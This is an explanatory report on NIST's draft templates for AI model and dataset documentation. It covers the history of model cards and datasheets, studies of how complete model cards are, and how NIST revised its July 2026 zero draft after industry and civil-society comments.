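# NIST's documentation templates and evaluation guidance for AI systems as a public good

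## What AI documentation is, what NIST does, and why a shared template is a public good

AI documentation is written information about an AI model, or about a dataset that developers use to train or test one. It can be a web page, a PDF or a JSON file, which is structured text that software can read. It usually covers what the model is for, how its developer trained it, how it performed in tests and where it falls short. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidance on testing AI systems and templates for AI documentation, which list the fields that a description should or must contain. Using the guidance and templates is free and voluntary.

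To see why a template is useful, suppose a hospital is choosing between two models to summarise doctors' notes. One developer offers a PDF of more than a hundred pages, mostly about attempts to make the model misbehave. The other offers a web page with the model's architecture and its scores on a dozen benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The hospital wants to know whether anybody tried each model on clinical text, what went wrong, and whether the licence allows medical use. The answers could be under any heading in either document, or missing from both. Even if both developers report test results, they may have used different tests.

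*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 model cards (short structured documents that describe a model) on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of these names, information about evaluation under 52 and licence terms under 8. The paper also compared the documents for five leading models of late 2025. OpenAI had written most about safety tests, including tests by outside groups, while Meta had given space to the environmental footprint and to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. The number of section names probably overstates the difficulty for human readers, who will recognise a licence section under any of its eight names, but it is a fairer measure of the difficulty for software that has to extract the same fact from thousands of cards.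 The differences in content are a bigger problem for the hypothetical hospital. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) makes the same complaint from the perspective of companies that adopt AI systems, reporting that sections, metrics and categories of risk differ so much between developers that comparing vendors is exceedingly difficult.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), describes how documentation helps outsiders find candidate models, judge whether one suits their purpose, and then build on it with some idea of its known risks and what the developer has already done about them. Documentation also lets outsiders examine the developer's decisions. The developer may also benefit, since writing documentation brings together facts that were scattered across teams. But the work takes staff time, may slow releases, and could help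 an attacker or give away a trade secret. Amironesei and Dunietz decline to sort these effects into benefits and drawbacks, because that depends on who is judging. For example, good documentation helps other people build on a model, which not every developer wants.

### What NIST is and what it can do

Congress set up NIST in 1901 because, according to NIST (2009), American industry's measurement system was inferior to those of Britain and Germany. It was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988 and is now part of the Department of Commerce. Much of its work is still ordinary measurement, such as timekeeping. Computers send its internet time service more than 40 billion requests a day, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*. Its AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute.

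NIST calls itself a "non-regulatory federal agency" in its *General Information*, and IEEE's *NIST* adds that it does not enforce standards on a mandatory basis. So a developer that ignores a NIST template for describing models faces no penalty from NIST.

Congress gave NIST its AI duties in a law that is now part of *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code. The law required NIST's director to develop best practices for training datasets within a year of January 1, 2021, including standards for recording where the data came from, why it was created, what uses its owners authorise and which populations it includes or excludes. The director may also support voluntary standards and best practices on a list of subjects, including model documentation, but doesn't have to. The law also requires NIST to take part in developing AI standards, but none of these provisions lets it compel a company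 to follow one.

The same law ordered a "voluntary risk management framework", and in January 2023 NIST unveiled its AI Risk Management Framework, which gives general guidance to any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and testing is one component of it, as Washington Technology's *Lawmaker set to introduce bill to standardize AI system testing* (2024) points out. It helps an organisation decide how to manage risk, but it does not supply a form that two developers could fill in and a hospital could compare, which is roughly the gap that the later templates address. Some companies use the framework. News From The States quotes Bhavin Shah, the head of the AI company Moveworks, who told a House hearing that it contains "a lot of recommendations that we actually follow". That is one company's word, and following many recommendations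 in a broad framework is loose compliance.

Voluntary guidance can acquire legal force through statutes and courts. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's review for the Future of Privacy Forum, traces this for the 2023 framework. Texas gives companies that comply with it, or with another recognised framework, a defence if the state takes action against them. Colorado's original AI law went further and required companies that deploy AI to have a risk programme in line with such a framework, though a state working group later proposed removing the reference. Even where no statute mentions the framework, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look at what the industry's standards recommend. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures told Nextgov/FCW, in remarks that Washington Technology carried, that companies usually develop good practices first, these become standards,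 and regulation follows. NIST works early in this sequence, but a template written at that stage may later appear in a statute.

### Who makes standards, and what the words in them mean

A NIST template is not yet a voluntary consensus standard. Federal agencies must use such standards in buying and regulating, in place of standards made only for government, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Under Circular A-119, which the Office of Management and Budget revised in 2016 (White House, 2020), a voluntary consensus standard must come from a body whose process is open to interested parties and balanced, so that no single interest dominates. The body must also give participants due process, meaning notice, time to review drafts and a fair way to settle conflicting views, and it must hear appeals about procedure. Consensus means general agreement "but not necessarily unanimity". A document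 that NIST writes by itself does not qualify, however many people it consults, so the agency has a reason to hand its work to such a body.

The receiving end has several layers:

- **ISO and IEC** are the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. National standards bodies vote on ISO's standards.
- **SC 42** is their joint subcommittee on AI, at work since 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat.
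- **INCITS/AI** represents the United States in SC 42. Its formal name is now INCITS/Artificial Intelligence, but NIST still uses the shorter one.

ISO sets out six stages for developing a new international standard. The national bodies on the committee first vote for three months on whether to take on the project. A simple majority must approve, and at least five members must promise active support and name experts. A working group then writes drafts, with its members acting as independent experts rather than national delegates. The committee comments on the result until it reaches consensus. All full ISO members can then vote in a second three-month ballot, which requires two-thirds of the committee's voting members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. A final two-month vote with the same thresholds precedes publication. The three ballots take eight months in total,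 not counting the time for drafting and debate. NIST reports that people in the field want AI standards sooner than this and want a wider range of people involved. Its Zero Drafts project tries to meet both demands by writing a thorough preliminary draft with public input before the formal process begins.

It is unclear how balanced the process is in practice. INCITS's *AI*, the committee page, lists officers from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft. The participants named in INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* include IBM, Intel and Nvidia, as well as companies that mainly use AI, such as John Deere and the health provider Kaiser Permanente. At the international level, ISO gives Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation access to SC 42's documents as liaison organisations. These lists don't show who dominates the drafting, but anyone who wants the text to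 reflect buyers' interests probably shouldn't assume that a hospital choosing between two models takes part.

Standards use four words with fixed meanings, which the ISO/IEC drafting rules (*Directives Part 2*, 2021) cover under "verbal forms". NIST follows the same convention so that its text can enter the ISO system without being rewritten. The examples below paraphrase Amironesei and Dunietz.

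| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| shall | A requirement. An artifact that breaks it does not conform. | The artifact shall give enough information to tell which model it describes. |
| should | A recommendation. | Organisations should provide both human-readable and machine-readable versions. |
| may | A permission. | An artifact may contain extra fields of its own. |
| can | A possibility, stated as fact. | Documentation can help an attacker misuse a model. |

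An "artifact" here is the record itself, such as the PDF or the web page. In a voluntary standard, "shall" marks a requirement that a document must meet to conform. Newcomers tend to misread the word because in a statute it would create a legal duty. A developer that leaves out a required field breaks no law and only loses the right to say that its document follows the standard, unless a law or contract attaches other consequences. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for a German commission on workplace safety and standards, advise committees to decide each time whether a requirement is necessary and to consider dropping it if it is not. This choice is delicate for a template because each "shall" makes documents easier to compare but also gives developers another reason not to claim conformity.

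### Why private firms may not supply a good template

The usual argument for having a government write templates, even though developers or buyers could write their own, is that a template is a public good, meaning that one person's use does not use it up and it is hard to keep others from using it. *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets* (Tassey, 1999), written by a senior economist at NIST, argues that standards in general are technical infrastructure with "considerable public good content" and that firms commonly underinvest in infrastructure. Shared ways of describing and testing a product cut the cost of a sale because buyer and seller argue less over whether a claim is true. Tassey wrote about manufacturing and computing, and from inside an agency with some interest in the conclusion, so the argument is worth working through separately for AI templates.

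Any number of developers can use a template without leaving less of it for others. Most of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it, because whoever writes a good template bears the whole cost of research, drafts and meetings, while the savings are spread across every reader of every document that follows it. A template also becomes more valuable as more developers adopt it, since a buyer can use it to compare different developers' models only after a second developer has taken it up.

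Suppose there are 20 providers, each with its own documentation format, and 500 buyers. A buyer who looks at every provider has to learn 20 formats, so the buyers together have to learn a format up to 10,000 times (500 × 20). With one shared format, the 20 providers each learn to write it and the 500 buyers each learn to read it, so the total falls to 520.

The shared format saves less when each buyer compares fewer providers. If each buyer compares only two, separate formats require 1,000 cases of learning, against 520 for the shared format. If each buyer deals with a single provider, separate formats require 500, so the shared format is slightly worse. The large savings therefore depend on people who compare many models, such as auditors, researchers and big purchasers.

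The example also shows why nobody might design the template. If designing a good one takes as much effort as learning 1,000 formats, the total saving of 10,000 − 520 = 9,480 is more than nine times the effort. But a single buyer has only 19 fewer formats to learn, and a single provider saves nothing, since it must now learn an extra format. None of the 520 has reason to do the work alone. They could share the work, but each does better if the others do it.

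Adoption has a similar problem. When the first provider switches to the shared template, buyers still face 20 formats, so the provider's effort brings no benefit yet. Each switch after the first removes one format and saves up to 500 cases of a buyer having to learn it. Each provider therefore has a reason to wait and see whether others switch. A known public agency may help by giving providers an obvious template to converge on, but that is a hope about their behaviour and does not follow from the arithmetic.

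There can just as easily be too many templates. A large developer may well find it worthwhile to write a template that fits its own habits and shows its strengths, and if several do so, buyers are back where they started. The World Bank says that the motives of those who develop standards, in any field, can lead to too few standards or too many. Mamirov and colleagues see a surplus in AI documentation, where developers already face overlapping proposals for model cards, dataset descriptions and system cards, as well as the formats that regulators are working on. They warn that another free-standing framework would add to the surplus and might find few users. That warning applies to NIST's template as much as to any other. If ten of the 20 providers in the example adopt it and the other ten keep their own formats, a buyer who reads everything still has 11 formats to learn.

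The public-good argument shows that private supply *may* fail, but the model card spread without a government behind it. Tassey also warned that standardisation can prolong an old technology by discouraging investment in the next, and a template that fixed the wrong fields could presumably do similar harm. A public good must also be hard to keep others from using, and for a template that is partly a matter of choice. NIST gives its draft away, but the World Bank notes that consensus standards may sit behind a paywall. NIST does not expect to maintain its documentation template after handing it over. If SC 42 turned it into an ISO standard for sale, the free version could become outdated while the current one cost money.

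NIST has testimony that the savings are real, but no measurements of them. Amironesei and Dunietz write that many stakeholders, "most notably from industry", gave the agency strong indications that standard documentation would reduce the time, effort and expertise needed to write and read it. They give no figures and do not name the companies. The testimony is reasonably consistent with the arithmetic, but companies that expect regulation might also welcome a voluntary standard because they can help write it.

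### What a free template does not pay for

The public-good argument is only that a free template makes it easier to write and read the facts a developer is willing to publish. The template gives developers no incentive to disclose facts that are expensive to find out or embarrassing to admit.

Of the 100 model cards, more than 90 covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. Only about 65 had anything on safety evaluation, often superficial, and about 20 had anything on interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model produces its outputs. A common heading would replace the 97 names used for usage information, but it would not add safety evaluations to the 35 or so cards that have none. Mamirov and colleagues say developers hold back because thorough documentation takes dedicated staff, whom companies in a hurry to release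 would rather use elsewhere, and because details about data and training methods can help competitors. They add that voluntary guidelines offer only weak incentives to overcome either obstacle.

The World Bank makes a similar distinction between kinds of problem. Voluntary standards are mostly enough to spread good practice, and both voluntary and mandatory standards can help people coordinate on a common specification. When the seller knows something the buyer does not, the standards that help are mostly mandatory. The hospital cannot easily compare two formats, and it does not know what either developer has left out. NIST's template is meant to make documentation easier to compare, but it does much less to reveal omissions. Amironesei and Dunietz advise developers to omit private and proprietary information. That is reasonable for trade secrets, but an outsider cannot check how much a developer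 has decided to call proprietary.

A shared template might still help a little with disclosure. A missing topic is easy to overlook in a free-form document, but a buyer comparing two developers' templates can see who left a field blank and ask about it. The more the developer wants the sale, the more likely it is to answer. A large purchaser can require the template in its contracts and refuse to buy without it, while a single hospital can probably only ask.

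## Model cards and the template that spread without government

In 2018, well before NIST wrote any templates, researchers at technology companies and universities proposed datasheets for describing datasets and model cards for describing models. Most later AI documentation builds on these two templates. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist then at Google, co-wrote both proposals.

### How datasheets and model cards arose

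*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Datasets had nothing similar, although their flaws carry over into models trained on them. The proposed datasheet is a list of questions covering a dataset's whole life. The first questions cover why the creators made the dataset, who paid for it, what it contains, how they collected the data, and whether the people in it knew and consented. The rest cover how the creators cleaned and labelled the data, which uses suit it and which do not, how others can obtain it, and who will correct its errors.

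Gebru and colleagues spent about a year refining the questions. They wrote trial datasheets for two well-known datasets, which exposed gaps and redundancies, and then gave the questions to product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers deleted that section and moved its questions into the other sections. They also reworded questions that led to simple yes-or-no answers.

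Model cards followed in October 2018. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) wanted every released model to come with a record of one or two pages, for which they provided a template with nine sections. They worried mainly that a good average score can hide bad results for some people, so they asked developers to report results separately for groups such as older men or darker-skinned women. Their sample card for a smile detector showed that the program wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than other groups.

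| Section | What the developer should write |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version, what type, and under which licence |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment or surroundings that might change performance |
| Metrics | Which measures of performance the developer chose, and why |
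| Evaluation data | Which datasets the developer used for testing, and why |
| Training data | The same for training where possible, or at least the balance of groups in the data |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations such as age and sex |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, possible harms and steps taken against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else, such as groups missing from the tests |

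Mitchell and colleagues did not expect the template to keep developers honest. They let companies withhold proprietary details and wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creator. They thought standards strict enough to prevent misleading cards were unlikely soon, and recommended outside audits in addition to cards.

### The default card on Hugging Face

Hugging Face made the proposal routine practice. Each model on the site has a repository, a folder of files with a public page, and the card is the README file in that folder. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) lists the conventional sections as training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to start using the model. The environmental impact section and the starting instructions are additions to the 2018 template.

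The site's default template marks unanswered sections with "More Information Needed." This at least shows readers that something is missing, but it also lets a developer publish a card with all the right headings and almost no content. A program that checks only for headings will count that card as complete.

AutoNLP and AutoTrain, which build a model for the user, also write part of its card. Liang and colleagues found an environmental section in 639 cards and attributed 542 of these sections to the two tools because the text exactly matched the tools' wording. That leaves 97 that people may have written, or 0.3% of the cards in the study. Automatic entries work well for figures the software already has, such as the emissions from a training run it has just carried out, but the software has no record of which uses of the model would be unwise.

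### What developers leave out

Liang and colleagues examined all 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face on October 1, 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, although those models attracted 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used a program to search the cards for keywords that indicate each section.

| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of the top 100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
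| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The top 100 cards belong to the most downloaded models. They are also longer, at 521 words on average against 191 for all cards.

Many of the sections that do exist contain little detail. The researchers sorted the sentences by topic and found test results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. The results were usually single overall scores, so the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues cared most about was mostly missing. Among the top 100 cards, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but a hospital can't use it to find out where the model fails.

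These figures are four years old, and the site is far larger now. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models and studied the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. It used a tool that compiles the information in each repository into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model. The tool found a licence for 73% of the models, training datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. The share with limitations is almost the same as in 2022, even though this sample leaves out the least used models. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but there is little sign of improvement.

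The tool also misses things. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which can hardly be right and presumably results from how it parses the cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) ran a keyword check on 18 popular cards and found that 12 had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The card for the image generator Stable Diffusion had nearly all of these.

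The hundred cards that Mamirov and colleagues checked look much better, both on evaluation and in other areas. About 60% named out-of-scope uses. Those cards cover many types and sizes of model, and probably include few of the nearly empty cards that make up much of the site. A buyer who considers only well-known models will therefore see better documentation than the averages suggest.

Even good model cards omit whole subjects. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compiled 43 ethical requirements from 26 AI ethics guidelines, three documentation templates, earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. Earlier studies had praised five of the ten cards, and the other five were for models trending in early 2025. The praised cards together covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the trending ones 11. All ten described the quality of their data, training or results.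 None described how users could get an explanation of the model's outputs, and only one reported an audit. Ten cards are a small sample, but half were chosen for being good, so typical cards are probably worse.

Some of this gap comes from the template, since the 2018 model card covers only 20 of the 43 requirements. Puhlfürß and colleagues also suspect that the template encouraged neglect of ethics by treating it as a vague topic near the end of the document. Gebru and colleagues similarly saw product teams avoid a separate section on ethics. Designers of a new template could guard against this by putting questions about harm next to the use or data they concern.

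### Why the fields stay empty

The fullest section of a model card is the one that takes the developer the least work. Anyone who trains a model already knows the training settings, but has to run tests to learn where the model fails. A Hugging Face user study, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that limitations and uses were the hardest sections to write.

Writing a model card does not take long. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues ran in November 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models whose cards were missing or very short, taking an average of 40 minutes for each. At that rate, cards for the 42,859 models without one would have taken about 28,600 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person. That is a lot for a central team, but little for developers who each document their own models. Lack of time may explain why a hobbyist who expects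 no users doesn't write a card. It is a weaker explanation when a model has thousands of users, unless what developers lack is time for testing.

Developers may also see little reward for writing better cards. The experiment compared downloads of the 42 models with those of 92 similar ones for three weeks before and after the new cards appeared. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second, of 16 models, they rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group did not change significantly. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why only one batch responded. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a good card attracts users.

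Large companies have the staff and the users, so they are a good test of whether resources are the main obstacle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many purposes, on 100 indicators. It counts information that a company publishes anywhere, so it measures disclosure in general rather than model cards. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects this has. Most published test results, but none adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, which makes high scores hard to interpret. According to the project's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford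 CRFM, 2025), six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

The average had been 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, so some of the fall comes from a harder test. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report for the index also fell, from 74% to 30%.

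IBM's score is strong evidence that a company with commercial secrets can disclose this much. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Perhaps business customers ask more questions and can switch suppliers, although three companies are too few to be sure. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google and OpenAI, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. The scores suggest that incentives matter more than resources among large developers. The cost of testing probably matters more for small ones.

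A completed field can also mislead, because nobody reviews a model card before it is published. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see cards as marketing. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research on a significant gap between the performance providers claim and the performance users get when they run the models themselves. Counting completed sections therefore overstates the quality of documentation, because a selective or inflated answer counts the same as a careful one.

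### Cards that language models write

A language model could write the cards that developers don't. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well this works. It uses 2,541 sets of three documents about the same model or dataset: a research paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page. Three small language models each drafted a card from all three documents, and larger ones merged the drafts and checked them against the originals to produce a reference card. The model under test has to write its own card from the paper alone.

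Completeness is the share of the reference card's filled fields that the tested model also fills. A model that fills 15 of 20 such fields scores 0.75. Three other language models also grade a sample of 500 cards for quality on a scale from 1 to 5, based on faithfulness to the source, relevance, accuracy, consistency and usefulness. A model can score well on quality while leaving out most of the fields. GPT-5-Mini scored 4.28 for quality but filled only 22% of the fields.

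Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, did best, with a quality score of 4.55 and 79% of the fields on model cards. It may have had an advantage because Zhang and colleagues had used the same model to pick out the evidence for the reference cards. Two human experts who rated a sample of 100 reference cards also disagreed about their quality, with one giving an average of about 4.4 out of 5 and the other about 3.7.

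The tested models date from 2025, and current ones would probably find more of what is in a paper. The results by field suggest that better models will still be limited by what papers leave out. Averaged over all the models, completeness was above 70% for basic details and performance but below 50% for subjects such as ethical considerations and maintenance, which papers often cover only briefly. A language model can find a weakness that the developers mentioned in an appendix, but not one they never looked for. A high benchmark score would not reveal such omissions, because the benchmark does not count fields that are empty in the reference card.

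Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check. Gebru and colleagues had a more basic objection to automation. They wanted dataset creators to answer the questions by hand, starting before they collected any data, so that a troubling answer could still change what they did. A card that software writes after release may help readers, but it comes too late to change how the creators built the dataset.

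### What the platform achieved

Shared templates are hard to establish because developers wait to see whether others will switch. Hugging Face largely solved this problem because developers were already uploading their models to its site, where the card had a fixed place. NIST has no such site, so its template will depend on platforms, buyers or regulators to introduce it to developers. NIST has since compared its template with the cards on Hugging Face. Most cards on that platform, which hosts nearly three million models, lack evaluations or limitations even though the template is familiar.

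## How NIST wrote its documentation draft and what commenters asked for

NIST is relying on standards organisations to spread its template. It announced a pilot, the Zero Drafts project, in March 2025. A "zero draft" is the version NIST gives a standards organisation before that organisation begins its own drafting. The documentation text became the pilot's first full public draft in July 2026.

### From four topics to a draft

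NIST first proposed four topics and asked the public which mattered most, how broad each should be and what existing work to build on. It chose documentation and the testing of AI systems, and adjusted both to minimize overlap with standards already being developed. It set aside the other two topics, a common vocabulary for the parts and makers of AI systems and technical measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of synthetic content. It may return to these if it extends the project beyond the pilot.

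For each chosen topic, NIST publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a full draft, revises it after more comments, and submits the result as a proposal for a new standard. The documentation text is to go to INCITS/AI, which can then propose it to SC 42. The outline was open for comment from September 12 to October 17, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation for proposed zero draft*. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) announced the full draft on July 31, 2026, with comments due by September 16.

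SC 42 would therefore start from a complete text that outsiders had already criticised twice. That should save the committee some drafting time, but it does not by itself shorten ISO's three ballots. The July draft appeared about 16 months after NIST announced the project, and at least one revision was still to come. Nobody knows yet whether the zero draft will save more time in committee than it took to write.

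### What NIST controls after the handover

NIST keeps almost no formal power over the text. INCITS/AI has to agree to propose it, SC 42 has to accept it as a project, and the committee's members can then change anything in it. A commenter who persuades NIST to add a field may therefore see it removed, and may have to argue for it again in a committee where companies have more seats.

In its *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST expected to have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor" to a national standards body. In the July 2026 draft, Amironesei and Dunietz write that the agency expects to "contribute heavily" while remaining one of many contributors. The two statements are compatible, since contributing heavily brings no extra votes. But the people who wrote the text and read the comments will know it better than most committee members, which probably gives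 them more influence than the formal rules suggest.

The handover also affects whether the template stays a public good. ISO usually charges for its standards, and NIST mentions no free edition of this one in its outline or draft. If SC 42 changed the fields and sold the result, a small developer would have to buy the current standard to be sure of conforming to it, and so would a hospital checking a developer's claim to conform. People who only read finished documents would lose less, because they would see the headings for free.

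### What commenters said about the outline

The outline of September 2025 ran to about 40 pages, mostly bullet points. It contained a short template for datasets with six fields and one for models with eight, with longer examples of both in appendices. NIST wrote that "All fields in each template should be provided"; in ISO's vocabulary, "should" marks a recommendation. Under each field, NIST listed facts that developers might give and let them choose any subset. It asked reviewers how strict the final text should be, and which fields, if any, developers would have to include to claim that a document follows the template.

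Two business groups thought even this went too far. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for less prescriptive language. He wanted NIST to leave out algorithm types, model size, and hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training, such as how quickly the model adjusts to new examples. He also warned that detailed documentation of training data could breach licences and contracts and expose companies to lawsuits. The Chamber declined to comment on the appendices until NIST had dealt with these points.

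The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents 43 companies, including IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Extended Outline* (2025) objected to publishing details of how developers select, clean, enrich and label data and how they train models. BSA argued that this would help competitors and attackers and would not be feasible in practice. It pointed out that even the European Union, whose approach it considers extremely prescriptive, accepts a general description of private or licensed datasets in public summaries of training data.

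BSA overstated the outline's requirements when it wrote that the categories of information "necessarily" require companies to disclose secrets. NIST had only recommended the fields, let developers choose what to put in them, and advised them to omit proprietary information. IBM, a BSA member, ranked first in the 2025 transparency index, which also casts some doubt on the claim that companies could not comply, although the index does not cover exactly the same facts as NIST's outline.

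BSA still had some reason to worry about a recommendation, since statutes and courts can give voluntary guidance legal force. A developer that leaves a recommended field empty might later have to explain why. It is therefore rational for companies to contest the wording before it ends up in a statute or contract.

BSA mainly proposed giving different audiences different documents. Regulators would get the most information, companies that build on a model would get enough technical detail to do so, and the public would get a plain-language overview. BSA fairly noted that NIST had recognised these audiences in its guidance but offered one set of public fields for all of them. A plain overview would probably serve a casual reader better than a list of preprocessing steps.

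BSA's proposal would serve the hypothetical hospital less well, because a developer could reserve some details for business partners who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The hospital needs those details while it is still deciding which vendors to talk to, and at that stage it can see only what is public. Researchers and auditors who compare many models would have the same difficulty.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, wanted NIST to go further. According to *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE, CDT asked for clearer advice on what to document first, how to adapt the templates to an organisation's size, and how often to update the documentation. It wanted separate descriptions of the data for pretraining (the long first stage of training), fine-tuning and evaluation,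 because each affects fairness and accountability differently. It also wanted developers to disclose whether their training and test data overlap. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being good at the task.

In a smaller point, CDT asked NIST to cover both meanings of "robustness", which can refer to resistance to deliberate manipulation or to steady performance when conditions change. NIST had already named both in the outline's longer model template, but under a single field. A developer could fill that field with results on one kind and leave readers to assume the other was fine.

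All three organisations welcomed the attempt to make documentation more consistent, and the two business groups asked NIST to build on what companies already do. Richards mentioned model cards and ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. BSA asked for a map showing how the new standard relates to other requirements, including those of California and the EU.

### What changed in the July 2026 draft

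| Request | Commenter | What NIST did |
|---|---|---|
| Use less prescriptive language | U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) | Required only one field in each basic template and made most of the others optional |
| Leave out algorithm types, model size and hyperparameters | Chamber | Kept all three as optional content |
| Allow general descriptions of sensitive data | BSA | Largely agreed: developers should describe undisclosed datasets only as far as their objectives allow |
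| Set different levels of detail for different audiences | BSA | Kept one public template, but let anyone write a profile for a particular context |
| Map the standard to other requirements | BSA | Began to consider an annex on other ISO/IEC standards, with no mention of laws |
| Separate pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation data | CDT | Added fields for the stage at which the developer used each dataset |
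| Disclose overlap between training and test data | CDT | Added no such field |
| Treat governance more fully | CDT | Added a governance field for datasets and recommended governance fields in both templates |
| Cover whole AI systems | CDT | Declined |

A profile extends the template by adding fields or making existing ones stricter. It cannot loosen them, so BSA could not use a profile to exempt its members from any part of the template.

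The biggest change is how strongly NIST asks for each field. In the outline, every developer should complete all the fields. In the July draft's basic model template, a developer must identify the model and should describe its governance. The other six fields, including evaluation, are optional. NIST moved its firmer requests into "default profiles", longer versions that developers can choose to follow instead. The default profile for models only recommends evaluation, so a developer using either version can publish a conforming document without test results.

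NIST's draft also added a rule, absent from the outline, about where developers put the information they publish. Anything that matches a field's description must appear in that field, or the field must point to it, and unrelated material must stay out. This may matter more than the number of required fields for software that extracts facts from thousands of documents, but it doesn't help a hospital if the developer has chosen not to answer the hospital's question.

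The revision is closer overall to what the Chamber wanted than to what CDT wanted, but that does not prove the Chamber's letter caused it. Amironesei and Dunietz do not link changes to particular comments, and NIST had asked everyone how strict the template should be, so many others may have given the same advice. The new fields for stages of training closely match CDT's request, though others may have requested them too.

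NIST's refusal to add a field for overlap between training and test data is harder to defend. The transparency index found that developers rarely volunteer this information, even though they can check for at least some overlap without revealing what the training data contain. A conscientious developer could mention overlap in the default profile's optional fields for the stability of test results and the limitations of training data, but a template is most useful for reminding developers who are less conscientious.

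Other parts of the text changed little. The draft keeps the outline's eight main fields for models and its advice to omit proprietary information. NIST had asked reviewers how to help organisations with trade-offs, such as between thoroughness and readability, but it still advises organisations to settle these according to their own context and objectives. On CDT's practical questions, NIST added that the effort should suit an organisation's size and that a document with information from after release should show when its developer last updated it. It did not say how often to update documents.

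NIST also dropped the suggestion that dataset creators record why they made the dataset. Datasheets include a question about this near the start, and the law behind NIST's AI work covers it too. The field for intended use captures some of this information, but it would not show, for example, that a company had collected the data for advertising before anyone thought of using them in medicine.

The July text also lacks its planned introduction and bibliography, and NIST has not decided whether to include a machine-readable example. Commenters had asked for concrete examples of completed fields. NIST responded by asking reviewers which kinds of example would help most, so developers had to judge the draft without seeing a finished document that follows it.

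### The dispute over whole systems

CDT's most serious objection was that the templates leave out the parts of an AI system other than the model. NIST defines an AI model as only an architecture and its parameters, the numbers set during training. Hardly anyone uses a model on its own. A hospital's note summariser would probably also have written instructions from the developer, a search tool that fetches patient records, an interface, and a guardrail classifier, a second program that checks the model's outputs and blocks some of them. The AI system is the model together with all of these parts.

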